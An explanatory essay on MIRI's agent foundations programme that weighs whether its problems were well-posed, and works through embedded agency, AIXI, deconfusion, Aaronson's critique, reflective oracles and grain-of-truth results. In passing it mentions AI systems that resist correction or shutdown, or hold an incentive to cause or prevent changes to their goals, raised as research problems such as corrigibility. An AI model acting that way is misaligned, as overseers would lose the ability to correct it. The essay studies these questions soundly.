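# Were the Problems of Agent Foundations Well-Posed Enough for Research to Make Progress?

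## What agent foundations tried to do, and the charge that its problems were ill-posed

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an agent that is part of the world it acts in would ideally reason and choose. It began mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley, California, whose researchers expected AI systems to eventually overtake human reasoning and wanted a theory of such systems before anyone built them. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the programme as a list of open problems. They grouped most of them under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", so much of the later debate uses the abbreviation HRAD.

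Critics say that MIRI's problems were ill-posed, with no definite theorems to prove and no test of success, and that this made progress slow. Defenders point to logical induction (a theory of how to give probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) and reflective oracles (a device that lets idealised agents reason about one another). They also argue that finding the right way to state a problem is itself research.

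Soares and Fallenstein argued that theory was needed because testing has limits. One of their examples is an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. A system much cleverer than its designers could find even stranger shortcuts. So besides tests, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why a practical system should solve it. The explanation would have to wait until such systems existed, but they thought that work on stating the problem could start at once.

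MIRI wanted an ideal model of intelligent action in general, similar to the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but chess programs approximate a search through it, and without the idea of the tree it is hard to say what makes a chess heuristic good.

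### The standard model of an agent, and where it fails

Textbook decision theory reduces choice to one operation, $\arg\max_a f(a)$: take the action $a$ with the highest score $f(a)$. Under uncertainty the score is expected utility, the average value of the outcomes that might follow the action, weighted by their probabilities. The most complete version of this picture is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown environment from nothing but experience. No computer could run it. At step $k$ it chooses

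$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer and $q$ is a program for it, $\ell(q)$ bits long. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. The last sum runs over every program that would turn the actions $a$ into the observations $o$ and rewards $r$, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so one extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight. Further left, sums alternate with maxima. The sums average over the observations and rewards the environment might return, and the maxima choose the best action at every step up to a horizon $m$.

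All of this assumes that the agent is outside its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to Alexei, a video-game player who sees only the screen, touches only the controller and can hold the entire game in his head. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and other things in it can copy, predict or alter her. They call her situation embedded agency, and the standard model is a poor guide for her in at least four respects.

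An agent that is part of its world cannot contain a full model of that world, because the model would have to include a full model of the agent. Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and shares a room with a thermostat whose state takes 10 bits. An exact description of the room, including the agent, generally takes 1,010 bits, which is more than the agent can store. The true description is therefore missing from the agent's hypotheses. Much of the theory of Bayesian learning assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that the reasoner gives positive prior probability to the way its environment, including the other agents in it, really behaves. Even without a grain of truth, a Bayesian who starts with probability $\pi(h)$ on a hypothesis $h$ never predicts worse than $h$ by more than $-\log \pi(h)$ on a logarithmic score. But this guarantee covers only prediction, and Demski and Garrabrant note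 that the agent's beliefs can still oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, and it can fail to identify causes.

Even AIXI, with its unlimited computing power, runs into this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an AIXI whose environment contains another AIXI. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour in this way, so an environment containing a second AIXI matches none of the hypotheses the first one considers.

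The standard model also assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box with one chute going in, two coming out, and a Rube Goldberg machine in between. Someone who does not know which machine is inside can be unsure where a ball will come out. Under probability theory, someone who knows the machine exactly must be certain, because the exit follows from the design. But real reasoners who know the full design are often still unsure, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Logical uncertainty is this uncertainty about statements that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out, such as the value of a distant digit of pi.

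Copies and predictors pose another problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The causal version of the standard recipe varies one player's action, holds the other's fixed, and recommends defection. But if the opponent is an exact copy running the same program, its action cannot stay fixed when the player's changes, and two copies following the recipe end up worse off than two that cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether this link extends to the same algorithm written in another programming language, or to an opponent that does the same thing 98% of the time.

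An agent can run into trouble just because someone else can predict its behavior. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a card that is High or Low and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she has drawn Low, she loses nothing by showing the card, so by a step-by-step calculation she should show it. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If she is the kind of player who shows low cards, he knows a hidden card must be high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws High, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. She would therefore want to commit beforehand to never showing, even though showing looks best once she has seen a low card.

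Finally, an embedded agent may build or become something smarter than itself. It cannot plan for this in the ordinary way, by working out what its successor will do in every situation, because an agent able to do that would already be as capable as the successor. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone, whose software engineers might be able to verify obeys the rules of engagement, with an artificial general that must run a whole war. Whoever appoints the general has to trust its reasoning in the abstract. But results going back to Gödel make it hard for one formal reasoner to certify another that reasons the same way.

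### The list of problems

The 2014 agenda contains fourteen "technical problems" and one "philosophical problem". Eight of the technical problems concern highly reliable agent design and fall under four topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself). The rest concern tolerance of human error and the specification of human values. Demski and Garrabrant later reorganized the field around Emmy, dividing it into four parts that they warn are heavily entangled.

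| Part | What it is about | Open problems in *Embedded Agency* | Related headings in the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | What "choosing the best action" means when the choice is one more fact about the world | Logical counterfactuals; copies and predictors; how to decide by earlier commitments under logical uncertainty | Decision theory |
| Embedded world-models | How to model a world larger than the modeller | Logical uncertainty; models at several levels of description; what to do when one's basic concepts turn out wrong | Realistic world-models; logical uncertainty |
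| Robust delegation | How to make a smarter successor that still serves one's goals | Vingean reflection; learning values; corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction | Vingean reflection; error tolerance; value specification |
| Subsystem alignment | How to stay one agent, without parts that pursue aims of their own | Searching for solutions without creating a hostile optimiser by accident | None of its own |

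A logical counterfactual, in the first row, is a claim about what would follow if a deterministic program gave an output it does not actually give. Logical uncertainty has its own row but is also relevant to the others. Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of it was probably necessary both for stating an embedded agent's learning problem and for any good account of counterfactuals.

Soares and Fallenstein called the 2014 problems tractable, meaning that they are "concrete and admit immediate progress", though they said it was less clear that anyone could solve them fully. Some do read as concrete questions, such as whether there is a utility function that would let an agent switch its preferences on demand without giving it any incentive to cause or prevent the switch. Others are harder to pin down. The problem of naturalized induction begins, "What, formally, is the induction problem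 faced by an intelligent agent embedded within" its environment, so an answer to that question would itself be a problem statement. Another problem calls for a "satisfactory" set of priors, and another for a "satisfactory" way to formalise logical counterfactuals, without specifying who or what must be satisfied.

### Deconfusion, and the charge against it

MIRI calls this kind of work *deconfusion*. In 2018, the year MIRI announced a change of strategy, Soares defined the term in a post for the organisation as getting to where one can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he was past the confusion, with no more talent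 than they had, because Georg Cantor and others had since produced better concepts that he could learn.

On this view, a researcher may do valuable work on a question that has no answer as currently posed. Soares wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that MIRI could not yet precisely name the problem of aligning AI, or making its aims the ones people intend. He also granted that researchers still had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible.

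Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has known MIRI's circle since its early days, objects to that. In an interview with Filan (2023), he said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments and data, because either one supplies "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong". Quantum computing relied on theory for decades, with hardly any experiments at an interesting scale, while deep learning has had enormous amounts of data and almost no theory. He thought the study of AI alignment had for decades had neither. MIRI's reasoning about arbitrarily powerful minds struck him as "almost a form of theology", though he did not mean this as mockery, since he thought the subject itself might be to blame. He advises anyone in that position to work on a small piece of the problem for which there is a theory or some data, as string theorists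 have done.

In its strongest form, the charge is more serious than vagueness. If researchers can detect mistakes only by their own taste, a wrong turn will feel like a right one, and ten years of clever work may leave them where they began. Proving theorems does not fully protect against this, because the theorems may be about the wrong object. But "no mathematical theory" cannot be literally true of a programme whose members published proofs. The complaint must be about how the proofs relate to the questions, and there are several versions of it.

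### Three senses of "well-posed"

A problem has a *definite statement* if a proof or a counterexample would settle it as written. It has a *success test* if researchers agree, before anyone finds a solution, on what would count as one. It has a *bearing on real systems* if someone has stated how solving it would help people understand or build actual AI systems. Aaronson's remark about theory concerns the definite statement. His demand for an external check is closer to a success test, and his wish to see how today's problems lead to the cosmic ones concerns bearing.

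The three do not always go together in practice. One example is the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant use to introduce counterfactuals. An agent may pick up a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Everyone agrees that it should take the ten. But an agent that knows its own program may be able to work out that it will take the ten. The probability of its taking the five is then zero, and the expected value of taking the five is $0/0$. We can test whether an agent gets this one case right, but a program with "take the ten" written into it would pass without giving us a theory of counterfactuals. The general question of which counterfactuals are correct had no definite statement in 2014 or in 2019.

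Work on priors over logical sentences had a different gap, the lack of a settled standard for judging them. Hutter and colleagues had defined a prior with attractive properties, and Soares and Fallenstein report a proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable procedure can approximate it. Whether it could be approximated was a precise question, and the proof settled it. But the agenda's larger question was which prior is satisfactory, and Soares and Fallenstein said it was "not yet clear which properties are desirable", or which are possible. Mathematicians can try to prove results about any given list of properties, but no list was authoritative enough to determine which prior is satisfactory.

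Even the complaint that AIXI fails as an embedded agent went without a proof for years. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) noted that writers usually assumed the most obvious repair would fail too. They stated that assumption precisely, set out to prove it, and found it partly right. The repair is an agent, "joint AIXI", that predicts its own actions and the world's responses with a single universal distribution, as if the same laws produced both. They considered about the simplest possible environment, one that echoes back each action, and proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes reliably certain of the echo. But they also proved that after a standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to one, the agent does learn every deterministic environment of the relevant kind. The negative result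 depends on an adversary choosing the actions, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

Several definitions of the embedded agent now exist. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, treats the environment as a universal computation that also simulates the agent, and describes what the agent can do in terms of the algorithmic complexity of its inputs and outputs. Orseau and Ring had gone further in 2012 and defined the agent as just some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Nobody disputes that this definition is exact, and Wyeth and Hutter grant that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

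Corrigibility, by contrast, is clearly relevant, since anyone who runs a powerful AI system will want to be able to correct it. But Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a formalisation of the intuitive notion "remains elusive", and they instead used a toy version about an agent with a shutdown button.

*Plausible cases for HRAD work* distinguishes two routes that defenders might have in mind by which agent foundations research could help make AI safe. On the first, becoming less confused helps the builders of advanced AI predict, explain and fix safety failures, and rough concepts are enough. On the second, researchers develop a precise theory and use it to build an agent they understand, which requires far more from the mathematics. MIRI's 2018 post denies that solutions would directly tell anyone how to build an aligned system, so it relies on the first route, where failure is also harder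 to detect.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson later gave an example of the kind of question he prefers, a conjecture by Paul Christiano about neural networks. The task is to tell from a network's weights whether they are purely random or whether the network has a special property, that every possible input produces at least one positive output. Christiano conjectured that whenever the property holds, there is a short piece of evidence for it that can be checked quickly. Aaronson doubts this, but he likes that the question has an answer, and that either answer would help show how far people can hope to understand networks from their weights. He contrasts this with attempts to verify that an AI "will be nice", where he thinks formalising the claim is something like 90% of the problem.

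But his own account partly supports the defenders. Christiano had first phrased the conjecture for random circuits because random neural networks caused difficulties. With some choices of the function that each artificial neuron computes, a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, and the two cases usually become impossible to tell apart. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar had to prove a theorem about which functions avoid this before anyone could properly ask the question about networks. They count this work, which consisted entirely of posing the problem, as progress.

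### Ill-posed, hard, or irrelevant

People who call a problem "ill-posed" often also mean that it is too hard. Whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve) is a well-posed problem that nobody has solved. Asked about progress on it, Aaronson says that researchers have solved many problems that any path to the answer would have to go through, but that nobody knows how much of the path is left. The problems of agent foundations could likewise be well-posed but hard, and slow progress would then not count against them. In the interview, Aaronson also complains about difficulty. He says that anyone who starts by assuming a mind as far beyond us as we are beyond orangutans has built futility into the premises. That is a reason to expect failure even on precisely stated problems.

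Whether a problem is relevant is also separate from whether it is well-posed. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains to a theorist that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. The theorist replies that the aim is to understand something that will also turn up in programs people do run. The programmer may be right that the theory will not help, but that would not make the theorist's question unclear.

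In 2018 Richard Ngo raised a further objection, to a view he called "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* describes this as the belief that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like biological fitness. Physicists can write down an equation for momentum, but fitness, though just as central to biology, depends on so much about an organism and its surroundings that no simple formula captures it. If intelligence resembles fitness, MIRI's questions, which lacked a good statement in 2014, may never get one, and deconfusion would have no end point. These were Ngo's doubts in 2018; he later reported in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he had accepted a job doing agent foundations research, which the employer then withdrew over his public political opinions. The disputants also disagree about what the dispute is, which is why the page on the topic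 has "something like" in its title.

Slow progress is consistent with all of these diagnoses, and also with a small staff, so the pace of the work doesn't show which is right. A theorem that answers one of the 2014 questions proves that the question, or a close variant, could be stated precisely, but it leaves open whether the answer matters to any real system. For the unsolved problems, how the attempts failed is informative. An impossibility proof suggests that the question was clear, while a series of proposals that each have some of the desired properties, with no agreement on whether any succeeds, suggests that there is no test for success. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether there is any neutral standard for judging one decision theory better than another, and if there isn't, some of the problems on MIRI's list lack such a standard too.

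Expert reviewers can show whether competent outsiders recognise a solution, though a reviewer who finds a result unimportant may be judging its relevance rather than its clarity. The researchers' own forecasts show how close they thought the answers were, and their later explanations show what they believe went wrong, though hindsight may distort those explanations. The history of science can show that a field may start from confused questions and still succeed, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens, because few historians study the confused fields that failed. Experiments on existing AI systems can begin to test whether the problems bear on real systems, but hardly any such evidence was available when MIRI drew up its list.

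## Theorems about agents that predict each other: reflective oracles

AIXI has no hypothesis that fits a world containing a second AIXI. Game theorists had run into much the same difficulty in the early 1990s and had already stated it as a mathematical problem.

Suppose several people play the same game repeatedly. Each knows their own payoffs, starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be following, updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and plays whatever looks best. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that if the players' beliefs are compatible with their actual strategies, they will eventually predict the play accurately. Their behaviour then approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. This holds if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others'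 strategies.

But the others are Bayesian learners too, and what they do depends on their own priors over strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that contains a player's best reply whenever the player is uncertain which strategy in the class an opponent follows.

A small class of policies can contain the best response to an opponent drawn from that class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Policy $\pi_t$ cooperates until step $t$ or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A Bayesian agent that believes its opponent follows one of these policies will cooperate until defection looks close enough and then defect forever, so its own policy is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat,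 which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about.

The class of all strategies doesn't work either. It contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, and usually no useful prior covers it. There are also trivial solutions, such as a class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium, in which the players have nothing to learn. After 1993 John Nachbar, and then Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that various desirable combinations of properties were impossible. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), it took 22 years for anyone to find a non-trivial class that worked.

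### Programs that read each other

The regress is easiest to see in matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the second program predicts that the first will play heads, it plays tails. But the first can predict that too, so it plays tails instead. The programs can't solve this by running each other, because each would be simulating a program that is simulating it, and neither would finish.

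The game theorist Ken Binmore had described this situation in 1987. He concluded that a machine cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game. A machine with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, can predict ordinary machines, but it still generally can't predict other machines that have the device.

Game theory usually handles players who predict each other by letting them randomise. In matching pennies, for example, neither player can exploit the other if both play heads with probability one half. But this approach requires listing the players first and treating them separately from everything else. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) objected to this separation, raising the problem of embedded agency within game theory. They wrote that players in the real world are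 "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds", and that an agent should be able to reason about an opponent as one more part of its environment.

### The definition, and a program that contradicts its own forecast

Their device takes two inputs, a program $M$ and a rational number $p$ between 0 and 1. The question it answers is, roughly, "Does $M$ return 1 with probability greater than $p$?" Programs may toss coins, and they may also consult the same device, so the question can be about a program that is itself asking such questions. Write $O(M,p)$ for the device's answer and $M^O$ for the program when it runs with access to $O$. For programs that are certain to halt with output 0 or 1, $O$ is a *reflective oracle* if

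$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p) = 1) = 1,$$
$$P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p) = 0) = 1.$$

When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random. Each call uses fresh randomness.

A reflective oracle avoids a version of the liar paradox by randomizing its answer. Suppose $M$ asks the oracle whether $M$ itself returns 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite, so that $M^O = 1 - O(M, 1/2)$. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The program then returns 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above one half, the first condition would force $q = 1$, and the program would never return 1. If $1-q$ were below one half, the second condition would force $q = 0$, and the program would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so every reflective oracle must have $q = 1/2$ for this question. The program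 then returns 1 exactly half the time, so neither condition applies and the oracle may answer at random.

One paradox avoided doesn't show that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently. To prove it, Fallenstein and Taylor, with Christiano, describe a candidate by two functions. One, "query", gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question. The other, "eval", gives the probability that each program returns 1. They then state which revisions of a candidate are acceptable:

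- The revised answer to $(M,p)$ must be 1 if $\text{eval}(M)$ is above $p$ and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any probability will do.
- The revised value of $\text{eval}(M)$ comes from running $M$ for one step. If that step is a coin toss, average the old values of the two programs that might result. If it is a call to the oracle, average them using the old answer probabilities. If $M$ halts, use its output.

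A candidate that is an acceptable revision of itself is a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, provided that the acceptable revisions of any candidate form a non-empty, closed and convex set and that limits preserve the relation between candidates and their acceptable revisions. The set is convex because the oracle can randomise its answers to borderline questions. If it had to answer them with 0 or 1, the allowed answers would be two separate points, which do not form a convex set, so the theorem would not apply. The liar program shows that no oracle with this restriction could exist.

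The same proof covers programs that might run forever. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may treat the program's probability of returning 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, and every program that consults it gets the same division. Later work depends on the proof covering such programs, because a learner that considers all programs will consider some that never halt.

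### How consistent predictions become a Nash equilibrium

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, without simulating anybody. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be the utilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, of what would happen after each action. Write a program $E$ that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}.$$

This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. If the outcomes are random, the same holds for their expected utilities. So the agent asks the oracle about $E$ with threshold one half and takes the action the oracle returns. In the simplest example, action 0 earns \$20 and action 1 earns \$15. Setting the utilities at 1 and 0.75 makes $E$ return 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the \$20.

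Nothing in this recipe changes if the environment contains other agents who choose in the same way. In matching pennies, let $x$ be the probability that the first player plays heads and $y$ the probability that the second does. Heads wins for the first player with probability $y$ and tails with probability $1-y$, so the first player's program $E_1$ returns "heads" with probability $\frac{y-(1-y)+1}{2} = y$. The second player wins when the coins differ, and the same calculation gives $1-x$ for $E_2$. The oracle's conditions now say:

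- if $y > 1/2$ then $x = 1$, and if $y < 1/2$ then $x = 0$;
- if $x < 1/2$ then $y = 1$, and if $x > 1/2$ then $y = 0$.

If $y$ is above one half, then $x = 1$, which forces $y = 0$. If $y$ is below one half, then $x = 0$, which forces $y = 1$. So $y$ must be one half, and $x$ must be too, because any other value would force $y$ to be 0 or 1. Each player therefore plays each move with probability one half, which is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. The randomness comes from the oracle, which has no other consistent way of answering, and not from any instruction to the players to randomise.

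Fallenstein and colleagues proved this in general. Agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask, and for every equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that leads the agents to it. Conversely, for any finite set of $n$ questions where each question's program asks at most $B$ questions, all from the set, one can construct a game with $n(2B+1)$ players whose equilibria give reflective answers to those $n$ questions. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore also find a finite piece of a reflective oracle.

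### A class of strategies with a grain of truth

The 2015 paper dealt with players who know the game and meet once. The existence proof also gave no procedure for finding a complete oracle. Leike and colleagues took up both limitations in a paper that an outside review of MIRI's research in 2016 left out.

Their procedure lists all questions in order and builds up tentative answers. At stage $k$ it has answers to the first $k$ questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It checks them by running each program in those questions for $k$ steps and adding up the probabilities of the outputs seen so far. If the answers pass, it moves on to $k+1$ questions with finer rounding. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries different earlier answers. Each stage has only finitely many possible sets of answers, so the procedure can return to it only finitely often, and each answer eventually converges.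 The oracle is therefore *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations to it, but no one can tell at any point how good the current one is.

Leike and colleagues proved that reflective oracles cannot in general tell which programs halt, even though they answer questions about programs' output probabilities. An oracle may randomise its answers to borderline questions, which removes too much information to decide halting.

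Their class consists of everything a coin-tossing program can compute with one fixed reflective oracle, including every computable strategy. They also showed that the class contains a Bayesian mixture over its own members, with the oracle used to distribute any missing probability, and an optimal policy for any environment in the class. The second of these results needs the trick with $E$ again. An agent can approximate the values of two actions ever more precisely, but if the values are exactly equal, approximation will never confirm it. Asking the oracle gives the agent an action in finite time, and when the values tie, either action is optimal. Together, these results show that for a wide range of priors over the class, a Bayesian agent's best reply is also in the class.

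A grain of truth does not guarantee that players will approach an equilibrium when they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues' example is again matching pennies, repeated forever. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Either could do better against such a predictable opponent, but each has a prior on which any departure from its routine very probably leads to zero reward forever. Both therefore keep to their routines and never approach an equilibrium, even though both have a grain of truth.

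*Thompson sampling* works. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. The randomness makes it explore. If every player does this over the class, then for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible response tends to 1. The players learn to respond well only in situations that arise, since they get no evidence about the rest. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that such players need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defecting forever is also an equilibrium, and which outcome they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

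### The correction of 2025

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about ordinary Bayesians playing a repeated game they know. The 2016 paper stated that this case followed immediately from its results, but it proved convergence only for Thompson samplers. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor from the earlier paper, the 2016 work did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. It never explicitly constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs, and it wrongly claimed that the players must know that the others are Bayesian.

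To close the gap, Wyeth and colleagues needed a single strategy $\zeta$ in the class that could represent a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For every strategy $\pi$ in the class, there had to be a constant $c > 0$ with $\zeta \geq c\pi$, so that $\zeta$ gives any course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\pi$ gives it. A weighted average of all the strategies would work if the weights added up to one, but the usual weights, which favour simple programs, add up to less, so the average is not a proper strategy. They instead wrote a program that uses its own source code to query the oracle about its own completed output, and rescales its probabilities by the answer. They could then check the conditions of the 1993 theorem and conclude that the Bayesians' play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium.

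A Bayesian never needs to randomise, because some deterministic action is always at least as good. Yet in matching pennies, impatient Bayesians end up playing close to half heads and half tails.

The reflective class gets past the impossibility theorems because it breaks one of the assumptions in Nachbar's proof. The proof assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the first plays with more than some fixed probability. But if we number all the programs, the reflective class contains a strategy that at step $t$ asks the oracle what program $t$ is likely to do and then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is program $t$ for some $t$, so at step $t$ it takes an action that this contrary strategy never takes.

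Foster and Young's argument is harder to answer. They add a tiny random real number to each payoff. Two actions will then almost never be worth exactly the same, so a rational player in matching pennies almost never has a reason to randomise. A player who doesn't randomise is predictable, and an opponent who had learned to predict it would exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class contains only countably many possibilities, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued disturbances. They also say that, by sharing out the probability of programs that never halt, the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the theorem, but it also shows that the players randomise only because the oracle has balanced their beliefs precisely.

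### Putting AIXI inside its world

In 2015, before anyone had solved the game-theoretic problem, MIRI researchers Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor extended AIXI's set of hypotheses to include programs that consult a reflective oracle. The resulting agent, "reflective AIXI", is itself such a program.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why an ordinary oracle could not have done this. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method in AIXI, mixes the forecasts of all its hypotheses, and the mixture is harder to compute than the hypotheses themselves. Giving the predictor and its hypotheses a deterministic oracle doesn't solve this, because the predictor then covers more hypotheses and the oracle can't compute its forecasts. Any stronger oracle that can compute those forecasts also enlarges the set of hypotheses, and it can't compute the best predictor for the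 larger set. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to the same class as its hypotheses.

Kusum's main results concern the kind of failure that Wyeth and Hutter had proved for joint AIXI in its echoing environment. As a prediction problem, take a sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. The usual Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this. Let $\xi$ be the reflective predictor, and construct a rival, $\nu$, that predicts the repetition with certainty at even positions and simply copies $\xi$'s forecasts at odd ones. Because the class includes anything computable from $\xi$'s forecasts, $\nu$ is among the hypotheses that $\xi$ already covers. Hence, along any sequence $\alpha$ and for every length $n$,

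$$\sum_{t \le n} \log \frac{\nu(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})}{\xi(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})} \;\le\; (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that turns $\xi$'s forecasts into $\nu$'s and $C$ is a constant. At odd positions the two forecasts are identical and the logarithm is zero. At even positions $\nu$ gives the true bit probability 1, so each term is the penalty that $\xi$ pays for its doubt. The penalties have a finite total however long the sequence runs, so they must shrink to zero, and $\xi$ becomes certain of the repetition. This holds even if an adversary picks the odd bits. Kusum extends the argument to rules that give only a range of probabilities for the next bit. The paper is a fellowship project mentored by Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar, so it comes from the same small circle as much of this work.

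Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, a program can approximate the agent's behaviour in a way that nobody has shown to be possible for the original AIXI. Their main reservation, a serious one, is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the model implies about an agent that improves itself. Reflective AIXI can reason about other agents like itself, but unlike Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, it is not yet smaller than the world it lives in.

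Other researchers have used the oracle for agents that are uncertain about themselves. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own later actions as it would predict anything else, and picks the best next action given that prediction, rather than planning its whole future. Catt and colleagues argued that it eventually behaves optimally if its own policy is among the policies it considers, but they gave no class of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to give one, though a further technical condition in the argument remains unproved for any class.

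*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group based mainly at Google, goes further by giving agents beliefs about whole "universes", which are programs that generate everything, including the agent's own actions. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses even when it contains other agents of the same kind. Such an agent can learn about others from its own behaviour. If two agents run similar programs, one program can describe both briefly, so an agent whose prior favours short programs expects some similarity from the start. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so it cooperates. The paper proves that agents satisfying the grain of truth condition converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent does nearly the best it can by its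 own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. This guarantee is limited because those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

### What the oracle leaves open

Many reflective oracles exist, and they don't all lead to the same behaviour. For example, suppose two drivers want only to keep to the same side of the road. If $x$ and $y$ are their probabilities of keeping left, the oracle's conditions allow $x = y = 1$, $x = y = 0$, and also $x = y = 1/2$, where they collide half the time. The choice of oracle determines which of these happens. Game theorists have long wanted to know why players should settle on one equilibrium rather than another, and reflective oracles leave this unanswered because nothing in their definition explains why the players should have one oracle rather than another.

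All the players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is less troubling for an agent predicting itself. Wyeth and colleagues also leave open how special reflective oracles are among possible solutions to the grain of truth problem.

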